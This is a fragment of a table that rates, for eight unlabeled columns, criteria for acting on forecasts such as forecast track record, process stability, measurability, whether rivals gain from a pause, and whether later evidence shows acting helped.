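|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts have a long record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| The process is stable | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| People can measure the event | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
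| Acting leaves the hazard unchanged | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Forecaster and decision-maker are separate | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Rivals do not gain from a pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People can estimate the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Later evidence shows whether acting helped | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
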